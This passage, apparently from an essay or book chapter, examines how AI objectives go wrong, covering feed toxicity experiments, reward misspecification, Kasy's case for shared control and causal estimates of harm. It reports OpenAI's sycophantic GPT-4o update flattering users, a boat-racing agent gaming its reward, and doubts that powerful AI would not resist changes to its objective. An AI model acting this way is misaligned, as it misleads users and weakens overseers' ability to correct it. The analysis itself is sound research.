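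Removing content that looks harmful can also do harm. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) followed 664 people for six weeks and hid toxic posts and comments from some of them. In that group, symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding the same proportion of posts at random had no such effect.

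Loneliness also increased, by 0.34 SD, and the harm to mental health was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers. The researchers suggest this is because hostile posts also tell users what the people around them are talking about. This is plausible, but users were not randomly assigned to see more or fewer posts from peers. The main result also comes from a fairly small sample. The much larger study by Stray and colleagues, which included an algorithm that moved toxic posts down the feed, found no effect on wellbeing. A platform should not assume from either study that reducing toxicity will make users happier.

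### Approval in place of good advice

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, but began withdrawing the update four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy.

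OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, but users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The new signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

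The finished model also scored generally well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it chose to trust the users' response, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

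The A/B test could not expose the problem because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward, namely whether users liked what they had just read. An evaluation that uses the same proxy as the reward will tend to give good scores to whatever the reward produced. The Society of Actuaries' evaluation of the ten most widely used health algorithms had a similar flaw. It judged their accuracy by how well they predicted costs, so an algorithm that wrongly treated cost as a measure of need could score well.

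OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". According to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the version that became the April update won its A/B tests because users came back more often, and daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success. This complicates OpenAI's explanation, because return rates are a longer-term signal than a thumbs-up and they too favoured the flattering model.

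The Times also identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases are a strong reason to investigate, but they are not confined to the April update, and without a comparison group we cannot tell from them how many crises the chatbot caused, worsened or prevented.

An ordinary A/B test would probably miss harms of this kind. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to the same OpenAI statement. If a chatbot with that many users seriously harmed one in 100,000, it would harm 5,000 people, but a test on 10,000 users would most likely include none of them.

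Controlled studies of chatbots and wellbeing have mostly addressed other questions. In autumn 2024, before the update, researchers at OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people, according to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The researchers asked all 981 to use the chatbot daily, so the study could not show how they would have fared without it. In a 2026 trial of an AI-powered therapy app, which Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite as a benchmark, distressed women who used the app scored 0.29 standard deviations better on an index of depression and anxiety after six months. The trial is evidence that software can improve mental health, but the app provided cognitive behavioural therapy, an established treatment, so the result is little guide to the effects of a general assistant that learns from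 approval.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over concerns about a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. This policy lets experts override the proxy, and it would have stopped the April update if the company had acted on its testers' doubts.

### Rewarding one task out of several

Economists studied this problem in workplaces long before it arose in machine learning. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed employees whose employer can measure only some of their tasks. If the tasks compete for the employee's time, a bonus for the measured ones draws effort away from the rest. For instance, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores has a reason to drill pupils for the test and spend less time encouraging their curiosity. A fixed salary can then work better than a bonus, even if the employer has an excellent measure of one task. *Consequentialist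 Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) connects this literature with the problem of specifying rewards for AI systems.

In a small example of how the damage arises, an agent divides ten units of effort between a good *a*, which the reward measures, and a good *b*, which it doesn't. Welfare is √a + √b, so both goods matter, and each extra unit of a good adds less welfare than the one before.

| Measured good a (the reward) | Unmeasured good b | Welfare √a + √b |
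|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Shifting a little effort from *b* to *a* adds welfare at a rate of 1/(2√a) and removes it at a rate of 1/(2√b), so the shift increases welfare as long as *a* is smaller than *b*. If the agent starts at *a* = 2 and *b* = 8 and keeps shifting effort to *a*, the reward and welfare both rise until the split is even. A developer who tested the agent only in this range would conclude that *a* is a good proxy. Beyond the even split, the reward keeps rising while welfare falls. Welfare is back at its starting level when *a* = 8 and *b* = 2, and well below it when *a* = 10 and *b* = 0.

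An employee who cares about *b* for its own sake would stop short of 10 for *a* and 0 for *b* unless the bonus were enormous, but an algorithm whose reward contains only *a* has no reason to stop short.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) study a general version of this problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, resources are limited, and an AI system's reward depends on only J of those attributes (J < L). They derive the exact conditions under which maximising any such incomplete reward indefinitely makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low.

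In the example above, welfare cannot fall below 3.16, because √b is never negative. If welfare were ln a + ln b instead, it would fall without limit as *b* approached zero. The harm an incomplete reward can do therefore depends on whether people can manage without the things it leaves out.

The example also assumes that the agent wastes no effort, so more of one good always means less of the other. Real systems may have room to improve both. When Stray and colleagues changed the ranking on X, time on the platform went up and polarisation went down, so X's algorithm had not been maximising time on the platform.

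Most of the effects on wellbeing and attitudes in the feed experiments were also below 0.2 SD, far short of a collapse. But those experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people for weeks or months, and did not change the incentives of everyone who posts. Milli and colleagues note that ranking by engagement may lead people to write more of the content it promotes, which such experiments cannot measure.

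In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) doubt that even careful developers can write complete rewards. Economists have long found that people cannot write complete contracts, because listing every circumstance is impossible or too expensive and courts cannot enforce terms that nobody can verify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that rewards have similar limits and that designers should plan for a reward that will be wrong in places.

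### What the remedies leave unsolved

A better label is the most direct remedy, and in the hospital case it removed most of the measured bias with little downside. But a reward can include everything relevant and still give some of it the wrong weight. Suppose a developer adds *b* to the reward in the example but gives it only half its proper weight, so the agent maximises √a + ½√b. The agent then chooses 8 and 2, and welfare is 4.24. This is far better than 3.16 but no better than the original split of 2 and 8.

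A new label can also share a flaw with the old one. A count of chronic conditions comes from medical records, which may miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor. The old label, cost, often understated the needs of these same people.

Platforms can ask people what they want instead of inferring it from their clicks. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed that ranked roughly 20 tweets per user by whether the user wanted to see more like them. It contained less anger and less partisan content than the engagement-based feed, but almost all of the reduction in partisan content came from dropping tweets by the user's political opponents. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The ratings measured each user's preferences but not the effects on everyone else. Much of this problem disappeared when the researchers broke ties between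 equally rated tweets in favour of less hostile ones, though somebody had to decide that hostility was bad. A pool of more than about 20 tweets per person might also have included more civil tweets from the other side.

Surveys also have practical limits. Few users answer them, and it is hard to combine the answers of people who disagree. A thumbs-up button is a very short survey, and it helped to produce a flattering chatbot. People may also fail to notice what is affecting them. In the experiment on toxic posts, participants with filtered feeds were no more likely than the others to report a change in their experience of social media, even though their mental health had worsened on average, so a survey about the quality of the feed would not have detected the harm.

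Some developers would rather reward long-term outcomes. Milli and colleagues describe one proposal, which treats a user's return to a platform as a sign that its recommendations had lasting value. Rewarding return visits should penalise posts that people click on and regret, if the regret keeps them away. It does not help when people return out of habit, loneliness or fear of missing out. The flattering version of ChatGPT did well on this measure.

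Measuring wellbeing itself would be better but takes time and many participants. A simple trial needs roughly 4,400 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 SD, the size of the benefit from leaving Facebook. The product may also change before the results arrive. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year, so results measured after six months would often apply to a version the company had already replaced.

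Slow measures can still be used to check a faster reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better by updating an incomplete reward over time than by setting it once. In the example, someone who measured welfare after each shift of effort would see it peak at 5 and 5 and could stop the agent there. This requires an independent measure of welfare and an operator willing to act on it while the reward is still rising.

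Another approach is to infer people's goals from their behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that a person's observed actions would maximise, but many reward functions fit the same actions. Someone who opens an app 40 times a day may enjoy it, may have a habit they would like to break, or may be afraid of missing a message. To choose between these explanations, the algorithm needs assumptions about the mistakes people make, and behaviour alone cannot confirm them. Milli and colleagues describe a method that partly avoids this problem by using passive behaviour, such as lingering on a post, only as far as it agrees with and predicts what users say they want, which means the method shares the limits of surveys.

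An algorithm's mistaken inferences may matter most for vulnerable users. Solheim and Wang (2026) report in *Algorithms and Parasitic Content on Social Media* that, in an earlier field experiment, social media algorithms suggested more weight-loss content to people who had shown an interest in body positivity, a movement that encourages people to accept their bodies as they are. They have registered a laboratory experiment to measure how such recommendations affect users' welfare.

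Even a perfect account of each person's goals would have to include what people would choose if they had options that nobody actually has. A student who would pay for everyone to leave a platform can only decide whether to leave by herself. If she stays, her behaviour shows that she prefers staying to being left out, and an algorithm that learned from it would try to keep her on the platform.

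## When the reward serves the operator and not the people affected

Some employers use algorithms to screen out job applicants who seem likely to join a union, which Kasy gives as an example of a contested use of AI. More accurate predictions would hurt union supporters, because fewer of them would get past the screening. The manufacturer of the hospital algorithm helped to correct its label after researchers showed that costs were a poor measure of need, but an employer who wants to keep a union out has no such error to correct.

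### Direct and social alignment

Korinek and Balwit distinguish these cases by whose goals a system serves. For direct alignment, the operator has to work out what it wants, convey this to the system and get the system to act on it, and each step can fail. In one of their examples, a man tells his phone to "call Jon" at 11 p.m., meaning his brother, but he had saved his brother as "Jonathan" and the call wakes his boss. Social alignment involves the same steps, but working out the goal is much harder because it has to take account of everyone the system affects, and these people disagree.

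The same algorithm can fail at direct alignment or at social alignment, depending on what its operator wants. Korinek and Balwit imagine Mark, who builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network and finds that it increases political polarisation. If this dismays him, the system fails at direct alignment because he gave it too narrow a goal. If he changes nothing, the system is doing what he wants but fails at social alignment.

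Outsiders often cannot tell whether a system's behavior is an engineering mistake or what the operator wanted, and the operator has an interest in calling it a mistake. When the chatbot Grok produced Nazi propaganda in 2025, Elon Musk, whose company developed it, said it had been "too compliant to user prompts". Autor treats this as an attempt to distract from the interests of Grok's owners. An operator's next actions are better evidence than its explanation. OpenAI began withdrawing the update that made its chatbot flatter users after four days, which suggests that it had not wanted that much flattery, although bad publicity can also prompt a withdrawal.

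Direct and social alignment differ because of externalities, which are effects on people who have not agreed to them and are not compensated. Korinek and Balwit mention surveillance, the manipulation of consumers, and lower wages when AI replaces workers. A socially aligned system would weigh these harms but would not have to avoid all of them, since replacing some jobs may be worthwhile if the gains are large enough.

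The concept of an externality fits the course example only in part. If the agency made mid-career workers attend, they would bear an externality, because the course lowers their chance of finding a job. But a long-term unemployed person whom the agency turns away is no worse off than if the agency did not exist, only worse off than if it used the places better. Whether that counts as a harm depends on what the agency owes them. Since the government pays for the course to get people into work, they have a reasonable claim. It is harder to say what a private company owes to people it never deals with.

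### What contracts leave out

The government could try to protect jobseekers through its contract with the agency, but contracts always have gaps. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* describes a robot whose reward depends only on moving boxes across a room. If a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over. For a human worker, laws and customs fill the gap. Even if the contract doesn't mention the vase, the worker walks around it, because breaking it could lead to a fine, a bad reputation or a guilty conscience.

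Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need to draw on such outside norms too. They doubt that engineers can build in a community's norms in advance, because the right action depends on the situation. For example, breaking a vase while moving boxes matters much less if the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients.

The person who hired the worker would usually object to a broken vase, but in the course example the gap affects people who did not sign the contract. Those who signed may be happy with the gap, because the agency collects 75 fees and a minister can announce that 75 participants are in work.

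Economists' standard advice is to give ownership, and with it the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open, to the party whose decisions on those matters have the larger effect on joint profit. In the extreme case, an employer sells the firm to the worker, who then bears the full consequences of their own choices. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest similarly rewarding an AI system for the wider results of its work. An algorithm that tags photographs could earn part of its reward from the network's size, advertising revenue and staff retention. When Google's software tagged Black people as gorillas, it probably hurt the company on all these measures.

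A reward based on joint profit counts only the profit of the parties to the contract, so it protects outsiders only when harming them would reduce that profit. It would not help the long-term unemployed, because the agency loses nothing by turning them away.

### Kasy's argument for shared control

Kasy's first premise is that an AI system maximises one measurable quantity. This holds even for a language model, because its training combines several purposes into one score. Choosing how much each purpose counts is part of choosing the objective.

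His second premise is that people want different things from the same system. Suppose a platform charges €20 for a service and learns to predict the most that each customer would pay. It then charges €30 to a customer who would pay that much. The platform gains the €10 that the customer loses, so better predictions make the conflict worse.

The third premise is that whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy that AI needs also chooses its objective. For language models the amounts are enormous. Kasy cites an estimate by researchers at Google DeepMind of how a model's average prediction error L depends on its size N and the amount of training text D:

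L(N, D) = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28,

where A and B are constants and E is the error that no amount of scaling removes. Because the exponents are small, halving the part of the error that comes from limited data takes about 12 times as much text. Halving the part that comes from limited size takes a model nearly eight times as large. Few organisations can afford this, so a few of them choose the objectives of the largest models.

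This premise fits the makers of language models better than it fits the employment agency, which could run its algorithm on an ordinary computer. The fee in the agency's contract determines its objective, so rewriting the contract would change who gets a place on the course, while taking over a data centre would not. Kasy allows for such cases by adding that objectives reflect social power more generally, for instance in criminal justice and education.

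The argument also needs a reason why people cannot protect themselves individually, by refusing to share their data. Kasy's reason is that machine learning looks for patterns, and it can find them without any one person's records. He illustrates this with differential privacy, a method that adds randomness to whatever a database reveals. For every set S of possible reports, it guarantees that

P(report in S, with your data) ≤ e^ε · P(report in S, without your data),

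and the same with the two sides exchanged. If ε is 0.1, including your records makes no result more than about 10.5% likelier.

You therefore risk very little by selling your health records to an insurer that uses this method. But once enough people have sold theirs, the insurer can learn to predict a disease from public information and raise premiums for everyone at high risk, including people who never shared anything. Kasy concludes that individual rights over data cannot prevent such harms and that people need to make decisions about data together.

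Kasy concludes that the people whom algorithms affect need a say in what the algorithms maximise. A company that maximises profit will change its algorithms' objective only if doing so becomes more profitable, so outsiders need leverage over its profits. Workers can strike, consumers can boycott, and governments can tax, legislate and sue. Kasy also values self-determination for its own sake, so he would want people to have a say even if experts could pick the same objective for them.

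The long-term unemployed have little of this leverage. They have no labour to withhold from the agency, and they are not its customers.

### Reading welfare weights off decisions

Kasy and Abebe propose a way to measure whose interests an operator's decisions favour. They ask what welfare weights would make the decisions optimal if the operator were trying to maximise social welfare. Let τ(X) be the conditional effect, the average gain in the outcome Y among people with features X, and let ω(X) be their welfare weight. The operator would then choose the decision rule d(X) that maximises the mean of

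d(X) · (ω(X) · τ(X) − c).

The best rule approves a person if their weight times the effect on them, ω(X) · τ(X), exceeds the cost c. It turns down people for whom this product is below c, and it can use a lottery only when the two are equal. If we know the decisions and the effects, we can infer the weights.

In the course example, c is the social value that a place would have if it went to someone else. The agency's decision to give every place to graduates implies these limits:

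| Group | Effect of a place on the chance of work | Places received | Implied weight of one job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent graduates | +0.05 | 100 | At least 20c |
| Long-term unemployed | +0.25 | 0 | At most 4c |
| People with health problems | +0.02 | 0 | At most 50c |
| Mid-career workers | −0.05 | 0 | Any positive weight |

The first two limits reproduce the factor of five between a graduate's job and a long-term unemployed person's. We can infer much less from the decision about the value placed on jobs for people with health problems. The course helps them so little that even a high weight would not get them a place, so the decision is consistent with valuing their jobs more highly than graduates' jobs.

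Kasy and Abebe interpret these weights as a measure of social power. That interpretation needs care because the agency may never have compared the two groups. An agency that favours graduates would make the same decisions, and so have the same implied weights, as one that wrongly believes the course helps graduates most.

The formula can give odd results when applied to a lottery. If each group received 25 places, the formula would require weight times effect to equal c in every group. A graduate's job would again count five times as much as a long-term unemployed person's, and a mid-career worker's job would have a negative weight. Whoever set up the lottery probably either did not know the effects or cared about giving everyone an equal chance, which the formula leaves out. Few people would conclude that they were hostile to mid-career workers.

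The weights are more useful for challenging an agency's rule. An agency that had to publish the factor of five would have to defend it, dispute the estimated effects or change the rule. The factor depends heavily on these estimates. If the course raised the chance of work for the long-term unemployed by ten percentage points instead of 25, the factor would fall to two.

### Which conflict is primary

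Kasy argues that computer scientists tend to treat the harms of AI as optimisation errors, when the underlying problem is usually a conflict between people over the objective. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi also reject the story of humans against machines. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they trace current debates to 1990s science fiction, in which superintelligent machines either eliminated humanity or served it. That origin may explain why the story is popular, but it doesn't show that the fear is unjustified.

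Researchers who work on alignment reply that a better objective, however democratic, achieves nothing if the system pursues something else. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a case in which OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game. The system scored highly by circling targets on the course and never finished the race. A conflict of interest between people does not explain this behaviour well.

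*From Democratic Control to Generative Risk*, Tao's (2026) review of Kasy's book, raises a related problem with systems that only make predictions. A neural network trained to predict exam results may rely on hidden proxies or chance correlations, and publishing its objective, data and code would not necessarily reveal this. In a passage that Autor quotes with approval, Kasy writes that the choice of algorithm matters little because different algorithms make roughly the same predictions. This is plausible for predicting loan repayment, but less convincing for systems that take long series of actions, where small differences in what they have learned can add up.

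A public body would also want to change the objective as it learned more or as opinions shifted. In 2018 Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield noted that researchers who had studied the problem were not optimistic about designing powerful AI systems that would not resist or manipulate such changes. If those researchers were right, voting would not be enough for shared control unless this technical problem was also solved.

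Making an AI system do what its operator wants would not bring about shared control. A perfectly obedient system would screen out union supporters very effectively if an employer told it to. Korinek and Balwit therefore consider alignment with both the operator and society necessary, which seems right.

The remaining dispute is partly about what "primary" means. Kasy's claim concerns what usually goes wrong, and he supports it with examples of systems already in use. Many alignment researchers worry more about failures that could be rare but very large. Both could be right. To divide its money between the two problems, a government would also need to know how much harm each could do and how much the spending would reduce it.

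### Markets, taxes and courts

One objection to shared control of AI, which Autor raises, is that companies also use data, expertise and energy to make breakfast cereals, and nobody demands democratic control of those, because customers can stop buying them. Kasy answers by comparing AI with the enclosure of common land, an analogy Autor calls brilliant. Landowners turned shared fields into private property, and Kasy argues that AI companies are doing the same with the text, pictures and personal data that people have put online.

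Autor accepts that the data are still where people left them, but considers this practically meaningless if models trained on the data displace the illustrators, translators and reporters who created them. He adds that enclosure greatly increased agricultural productivity but had harmful effects on distribution. The comparison with enclosure is a good argument for asking who gains from AI, although it does not show that customers are powerless against every AI product.

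Competition helps most when the people affected are also the customers. Kasy points out that a phone company's customers can call people on other networks, whereas social media platforms deliberately prevent this. A law that made platforms connect with one another would work through the market by letting users leave without losing contact with their friends. Such a law would not help the jobseekers, because the agency's customer is the government.

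Even perfect markets would not settle how much each person's welfare should count. According to the first welfare theorem, if markets are perfectly competitive and cover everything people value, trade leads to a result in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that this result maximises a weighted sum of people's welfare, with low weights for those who started with little. If utility is the logarithm of income, a person with €100,000 has ten times the weight of a person with €10,000. According to a second theorem, perfect markets can also lead to any other distribution that society chooses if it first redistributes what people own, but that choice is political.

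Taxes and subsidies can correct externalities without anyone taking control of the operator. Korinek and Balwit prefer them to a ban when an activity does harm but is worth keeping in moderation. They are hard to set well. Suppose the government charged the agency 0.35 fees for each graduate on the course. A graduate's place would then earn 0.40 fees on average, while a place for a mid-career worker or a long-term unemployed person would still earn 0.45. The agency would have no reason to prefer either of these last two groups over the other, and if it chose mid-career workers, total employment would fall from 155 to 145. A bonus of slightly more than 0.30 fees for each long-term unemployed participant would work, but the government would have to know that this group benefits most.

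Korinek and Balwit also mention giving people the right to sue. Suing works better for a clear injury than for a lost chance. Of 100 long-term unemployed people whom the agency turned away, 80 would still be out of work. If the course harms nobody in this group, 25 of those 80 would have found a job with its help. Each of the 80 could therefore show only a 31% chance that they would have found a job if the agency had accepted them, and English and American courts generally require claimants to prove that the defendant more likely than not caused their loss.

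They also propose regulating AI systems directly, as well as their operators. Testing an algorithm for bias is easier than examining the separate judgements of many loan officers. They suggest impact assessments like those for roads and pipelines, because an operator may not know what harm it causes and may have little reason to find out.

Most of these remedies depend on democracy, since legislatures would have to adopt them, and Kasy also includes taxes and lawsuits among his levers. The disagreement is over whether the people affected should also help choose the objective. Where a government already controls the contract, as in the course example, better payments may be enough. The case for giving the people affected a direct say is stronger when an operator can change its objective faster than legislators can respond.

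### Giving affected people a say

In his research brief of January 2026, Kasy proposes two ways to let the people affected make decisions. One is sortition, familiar from juries, in which a random and representative group of these people meets regularly, hears evidence and makes decisions. The other is liquid democracy, in which everyone may vote on each question or delegate their vote to somebody else. Autor explains that this delegation can cover a single policy area and be withdrawn at any time. Kasy wants both methods to produce binding decisions, unlike many consultations, which companies can ignore. He would use them in workplaces and companies as well as in national politics.

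Reviewers prefer Kasy's account of the problem to his proposed solution. Hauser (2026), in *Oxford-Ökonom*, praises the clarity of Kasy's method but finds that he does not fully deliver the critique of power he promises. Tao notes that the book offers no detailed plan for the institutions. He also warns that AI systems can produce persuasive text and personalised misinformation, which could distort people's opinions before any panel meets. Autor expects some readers to be sceptical of an appeal to democracy, given the state of Western democracies, though he notes that Kasy has more in mind than elections.

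Democratic bodies can also neglect minorities. If the 400 jobseekers voted on how to divide the 100 places, any three of the four groups could outvote the fourth and take its share. The excluded group could then offer two of the others a better deal, so a later vote could overturn any division. A panel of 12 drawn by lot would include an average of three people with health problems, who could still lose every vote, and about 3% of such panels would include none.

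Guaranteed rights can limit this danger, but reserving ten places for people with health problems and giving the other 90 to the long-term unemployed would result in 2.3 fewer jobs on average. A panel could reasonably debate whether that trade-off is worthwhile. The agency already excludes three of the four groups without asking any of them.

A panel would need to know what the course does for each group. If it saw only the agency's records, it would learn that 75% of the graduates sent on the course had found work, and it might well vote to keep sending graduates on it.

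## Causal effects on groups and on individuals

The agency's records would also show the panel that 80 of the other 300 jobseekers, or 26.7%, are in work after six months. The course raises the graduates' employment rate by five percentage points, but the panel could mistake the 48-point gap between the graduates and the other jobseekers for the course's effect.

### Potential outcomes and selection bias

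Let a jobseeker's potential outcomes, Y(1) with the course and Y(0) without it, be 1 for having a job and 0 for not having one. The agency's files then contain

Y = D · Y(1) + (1 − D) · Y(0).

The formula reduces to Y(1) for participants, who have D = 1, and to Y(0) for everyone else, so we never observe both outcomes for the same person. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and more careful record-keeping would not solve it. The problem does not matter when people already know what a decision does. In an example that Raji and colleagues use, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a weather forecast, because the effect of umbrellas is already known.

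Researchers cannot observe the effect on one person, but they can estimate an average, because the mean of a difference equals the difference between the means:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)],

where E stands for the mean over a population. One set of people can supply the first mean and another set the second. The conditional effect τ(x) is the same average among people with features x:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x].

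In the course example, the four groups are equally large, so the average effect is the mean of their conditional effects, 6.75 points.

Comparing participants with everyone else mixes the effect of the course with differences that existed before it:

apparent effect = average effect on participants + selection bias.

Selection bias is the difference in Y(0), the outcome without the course, between people who take the course and people who do not. When the graduates get the places, it is 70 − 26.7 = 43.3 points. Adding the course's 5-point effect on them gives the apparent effect of 48.3 points. The table shows the apparent effect if the agency gave all its places to another group instead.

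| Group that gets the 100 places | In work on the course | In work among the other 300 | Apparent effect | True effect on the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent graduates | 75% | 26.7% | +48.3 | +5 |
| Mid-career workers | 45% | 33.3% | +11.7 | −5 |
| Long-term unemployed | 45% | 43.3% | +1.7 | +25 |
| People with health problems | 12% | 46.7% | −34.7 | +2 |

The comparison makes the course look helpful to the one group it harms, harmful to people with health problems, and almost useless to the people it helps most. It ranks the groups by their chances without the course.

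A lottery would remove the bias, because chance would decide who took part, and participants and non-participants would on average have done equally well without the course. If the agency drew 25 people at random from each group, on average 44.25% of participants and 37.5% of non-participants would be in work. The difference of 6.75 percentage points is the true average effect. Evaluators of deployed algorithms therefore look for lotteries, or for accidents that assign people in a similar way.

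### Averages that hide losers

If an agency put all 400 people on the course, 27 more of them would have a job. The agency could truthfully report a positive average effect, even though five fewer mid-career workers would have a job. Reporting the effect on each group would reveal this loss, but a group's average can also hide losses to individuals within the group.

Among the 100 long-term unemployed, 20 would have a job without the course and 45 would have one with it. The simplest explanation is that the course helps 25 people and harms nobody, but it might prevent some people from getting a job, for example by keeping them in a classroom when a suitable vacancy comes up. Let h be the number of people who would have a job without the course but not with it.

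| | In work with the course | Out of work with the course | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In work without the course | 20 − h | h | 20 |
| Out of work without the course | 25 + h | 55 − h | 80 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

No cell can be negative, so h lies between 0 and 20. At the upper limit, the course causes 20 people to lose their jobs and 45 others to find work.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives the general formula. If p₀ is the share of a group in work without the course and p₁ the share with it, the share harmed is

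at least max(0, p₀ − p₁) and at most min(p₀, 1 − p₁).

For the mid-career workers, p₀ is 50% and p₁ is 45%, so the course harms between 5 and 50 of the 100. If it harms 50, it also helps 45.

Even a perfect randomised trial with millions of participants could not narrow these ranges by itself. It would measure p₀ in people without the course and p₁ in people with it, and the results for the long-term unemployed would be 20% and 45% whether h was 0 or 20. Kallus proves that the data determine the share harmed only when, for each type of person, the outcome is certain either with the decision or without it. For instance, if nobody in a group could find work without the course, the course could not stop any of them from finding work. Researchers sometimes get an exact answer by assuming that a programme harms nobody, but this assumes the answer to the question being studied.

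The uncertainty also affects a rejected jobseeker's possible lawsuit. If the course harms nobody in the group, there is a 31% chance that the claimant lost a job because of the rejection. If it harms 20 people, it would have helped 45 of the 80 still out of work, and the chance rises to 56%. A court therefore could not determine from a randomized trial whether the rejection more likely than not led to the loss.

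More detailed data about people can narrow the range. If researchers knew only that 150 of the 400 jobseekers would work without the course and 177 with it, they could say that it harms between 0 and 150 people. Applying the formula to each group separately and adding the results gives a range of 5 to 105, which proves that the course harms somebody.

Kallus used this method on a French experiment that compared standard unemployment services with counselling by public and private providers. The outcome was whether people had a job within six months. Moving everyone from private to public counselling had a slightly positive average effect. The lower limit on the share harmed was zero when the analysis left out personal characteristics. Including them raised it above zero, even after allowing for sampling error, which suggests that the change would harm some people despite the positive average.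 The same was true of moving people from standard services to either kind of counselling. The characteristics predicted employment only weakly, so the estimated ranges for the share harmed stayed wide.

*Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) explains another way to narrow the range, which is to combine a trial with records of what people choose for themselves. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of the mid-career workers would volunteer for the course. When free to choose, 60% of the volunteers find work after taking it, and 70% of the others find work without it. In a trial that assigns the course regardless of their wishes, 45% of mid-career workers find work with it and 50% without it. The two groups are equal in size, so each trial result is the average of their rates. With the course, the volunteers' rate is 60%, so the others' rate must be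 30% to average 45%. Similarly, the others' rate without the course is 70%, so the volunteers' rate without it must be 30% to average 50%.

The course therefore raises the volunteers' chance of work by 30 points and lowers the non-volunteers' chance by 40, so it must harm at least 20 of the 100 mid-career workers, not just five. This calculation is valid only if the people in the trial resemble those outside it, and people who volunteer for research often don't.

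### Should harm that nobody can observe affect decisions?

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, argue that algorithms should avoid harming individuals even when the averages are equal. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients, and two treatments:

- Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. In total, 80% survive.
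- Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20%, half of whom would have recovered without it. Again 80% survive.

An algorithm that maximises survival ranks the two treatments equally. Richens and colleagues say doctors would prefer Treatment 1 because Treatment 2 kills 10% of patients who would otherwise have lived.

To represent this preference, they define the harm of an action as the expected amount by which people end up worse off than under a default, such as no treatment. Gains do not cancel losses in this calculation. They then subtract a penalty from ordinary utility U:

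V = U − λ · harm,

where λ sets how much extra weight harm receives. If U is the percentage of patients who survive and λ = 1, Treatment 1 scores 80 and Treatment 2 scores 70.

Penalising harm is different from avoiding risk. In another example, an AI assistant manages an investment and can make a trade that is certain to add $10 to the return. An assistant that penalises variation in returns never chooses this trade, because the trade leaves the variation unchanged. Instead, it shrinks the investment or even cancels it. An assistant that penalises harm never reduces the expected return, because it does not count losses that the market would have caused anyway as harm it caused.

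Richens and colleagues also study rewards that depend only on an algorithm's actions and the outcomes that follow. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, for any such reward there is some change in the environment after which maximising the reward causes needless harm, even if developers retrain the algorithm. The theorem does not give the probability of such a change.

One objection to penalising harm is that it can lead to more deaths. Suppose that under a third treatment 84% of patients are cured and 16% die, half of whom would have recovered without it. It scores 84 − 8 = 76 when λ = 1, so the formula still ranks Treatment 1 higher, even though four more patients in every 100 die under Treatment 1. Sarvet and Stensrud argue that if the outcome is death, a policy that gives individual harm extra weight will generally lead to more deaths than one that simply minimises them.

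They also object that nobody can check the harm. In a trial, 80% of patients would survive under Treatment 1 and under Treatment 2, compared with 50% without treatment. By Kallus's formula, the share harmed would lie between 0 and 20% for both treatments, so doctors could not tell from the trial which treatment was which. They would need other evidence, such as autopsies showing that the drug had destroyed patients' livers. Such evidence sometimes exists in medicine, but it is hard to imagine comparable evidence for a missed vacancy.

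The same difficulty affects Richens and colleagues' analysis of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. In their model, fitted to trial data, a somewhat lower dose reduced expected harm by 90% and average benefit by only 2%. But the 90% figure depends on the model's assumptions about how the same patients would have fared without the drug.

Sarvet and Stensrud propose that a treatment harms a patient if people with the same relevant features do worse with it on average. By this standard, sending a mid-career worker on the course is harmful and sending a long-term unemployed person is not, whatever happens to either afterwards. This is closer to how medicine judges doctors, who may prescribe any treatment that trials have found to be as good as the alternative, even though some patients would have done better on the other one.

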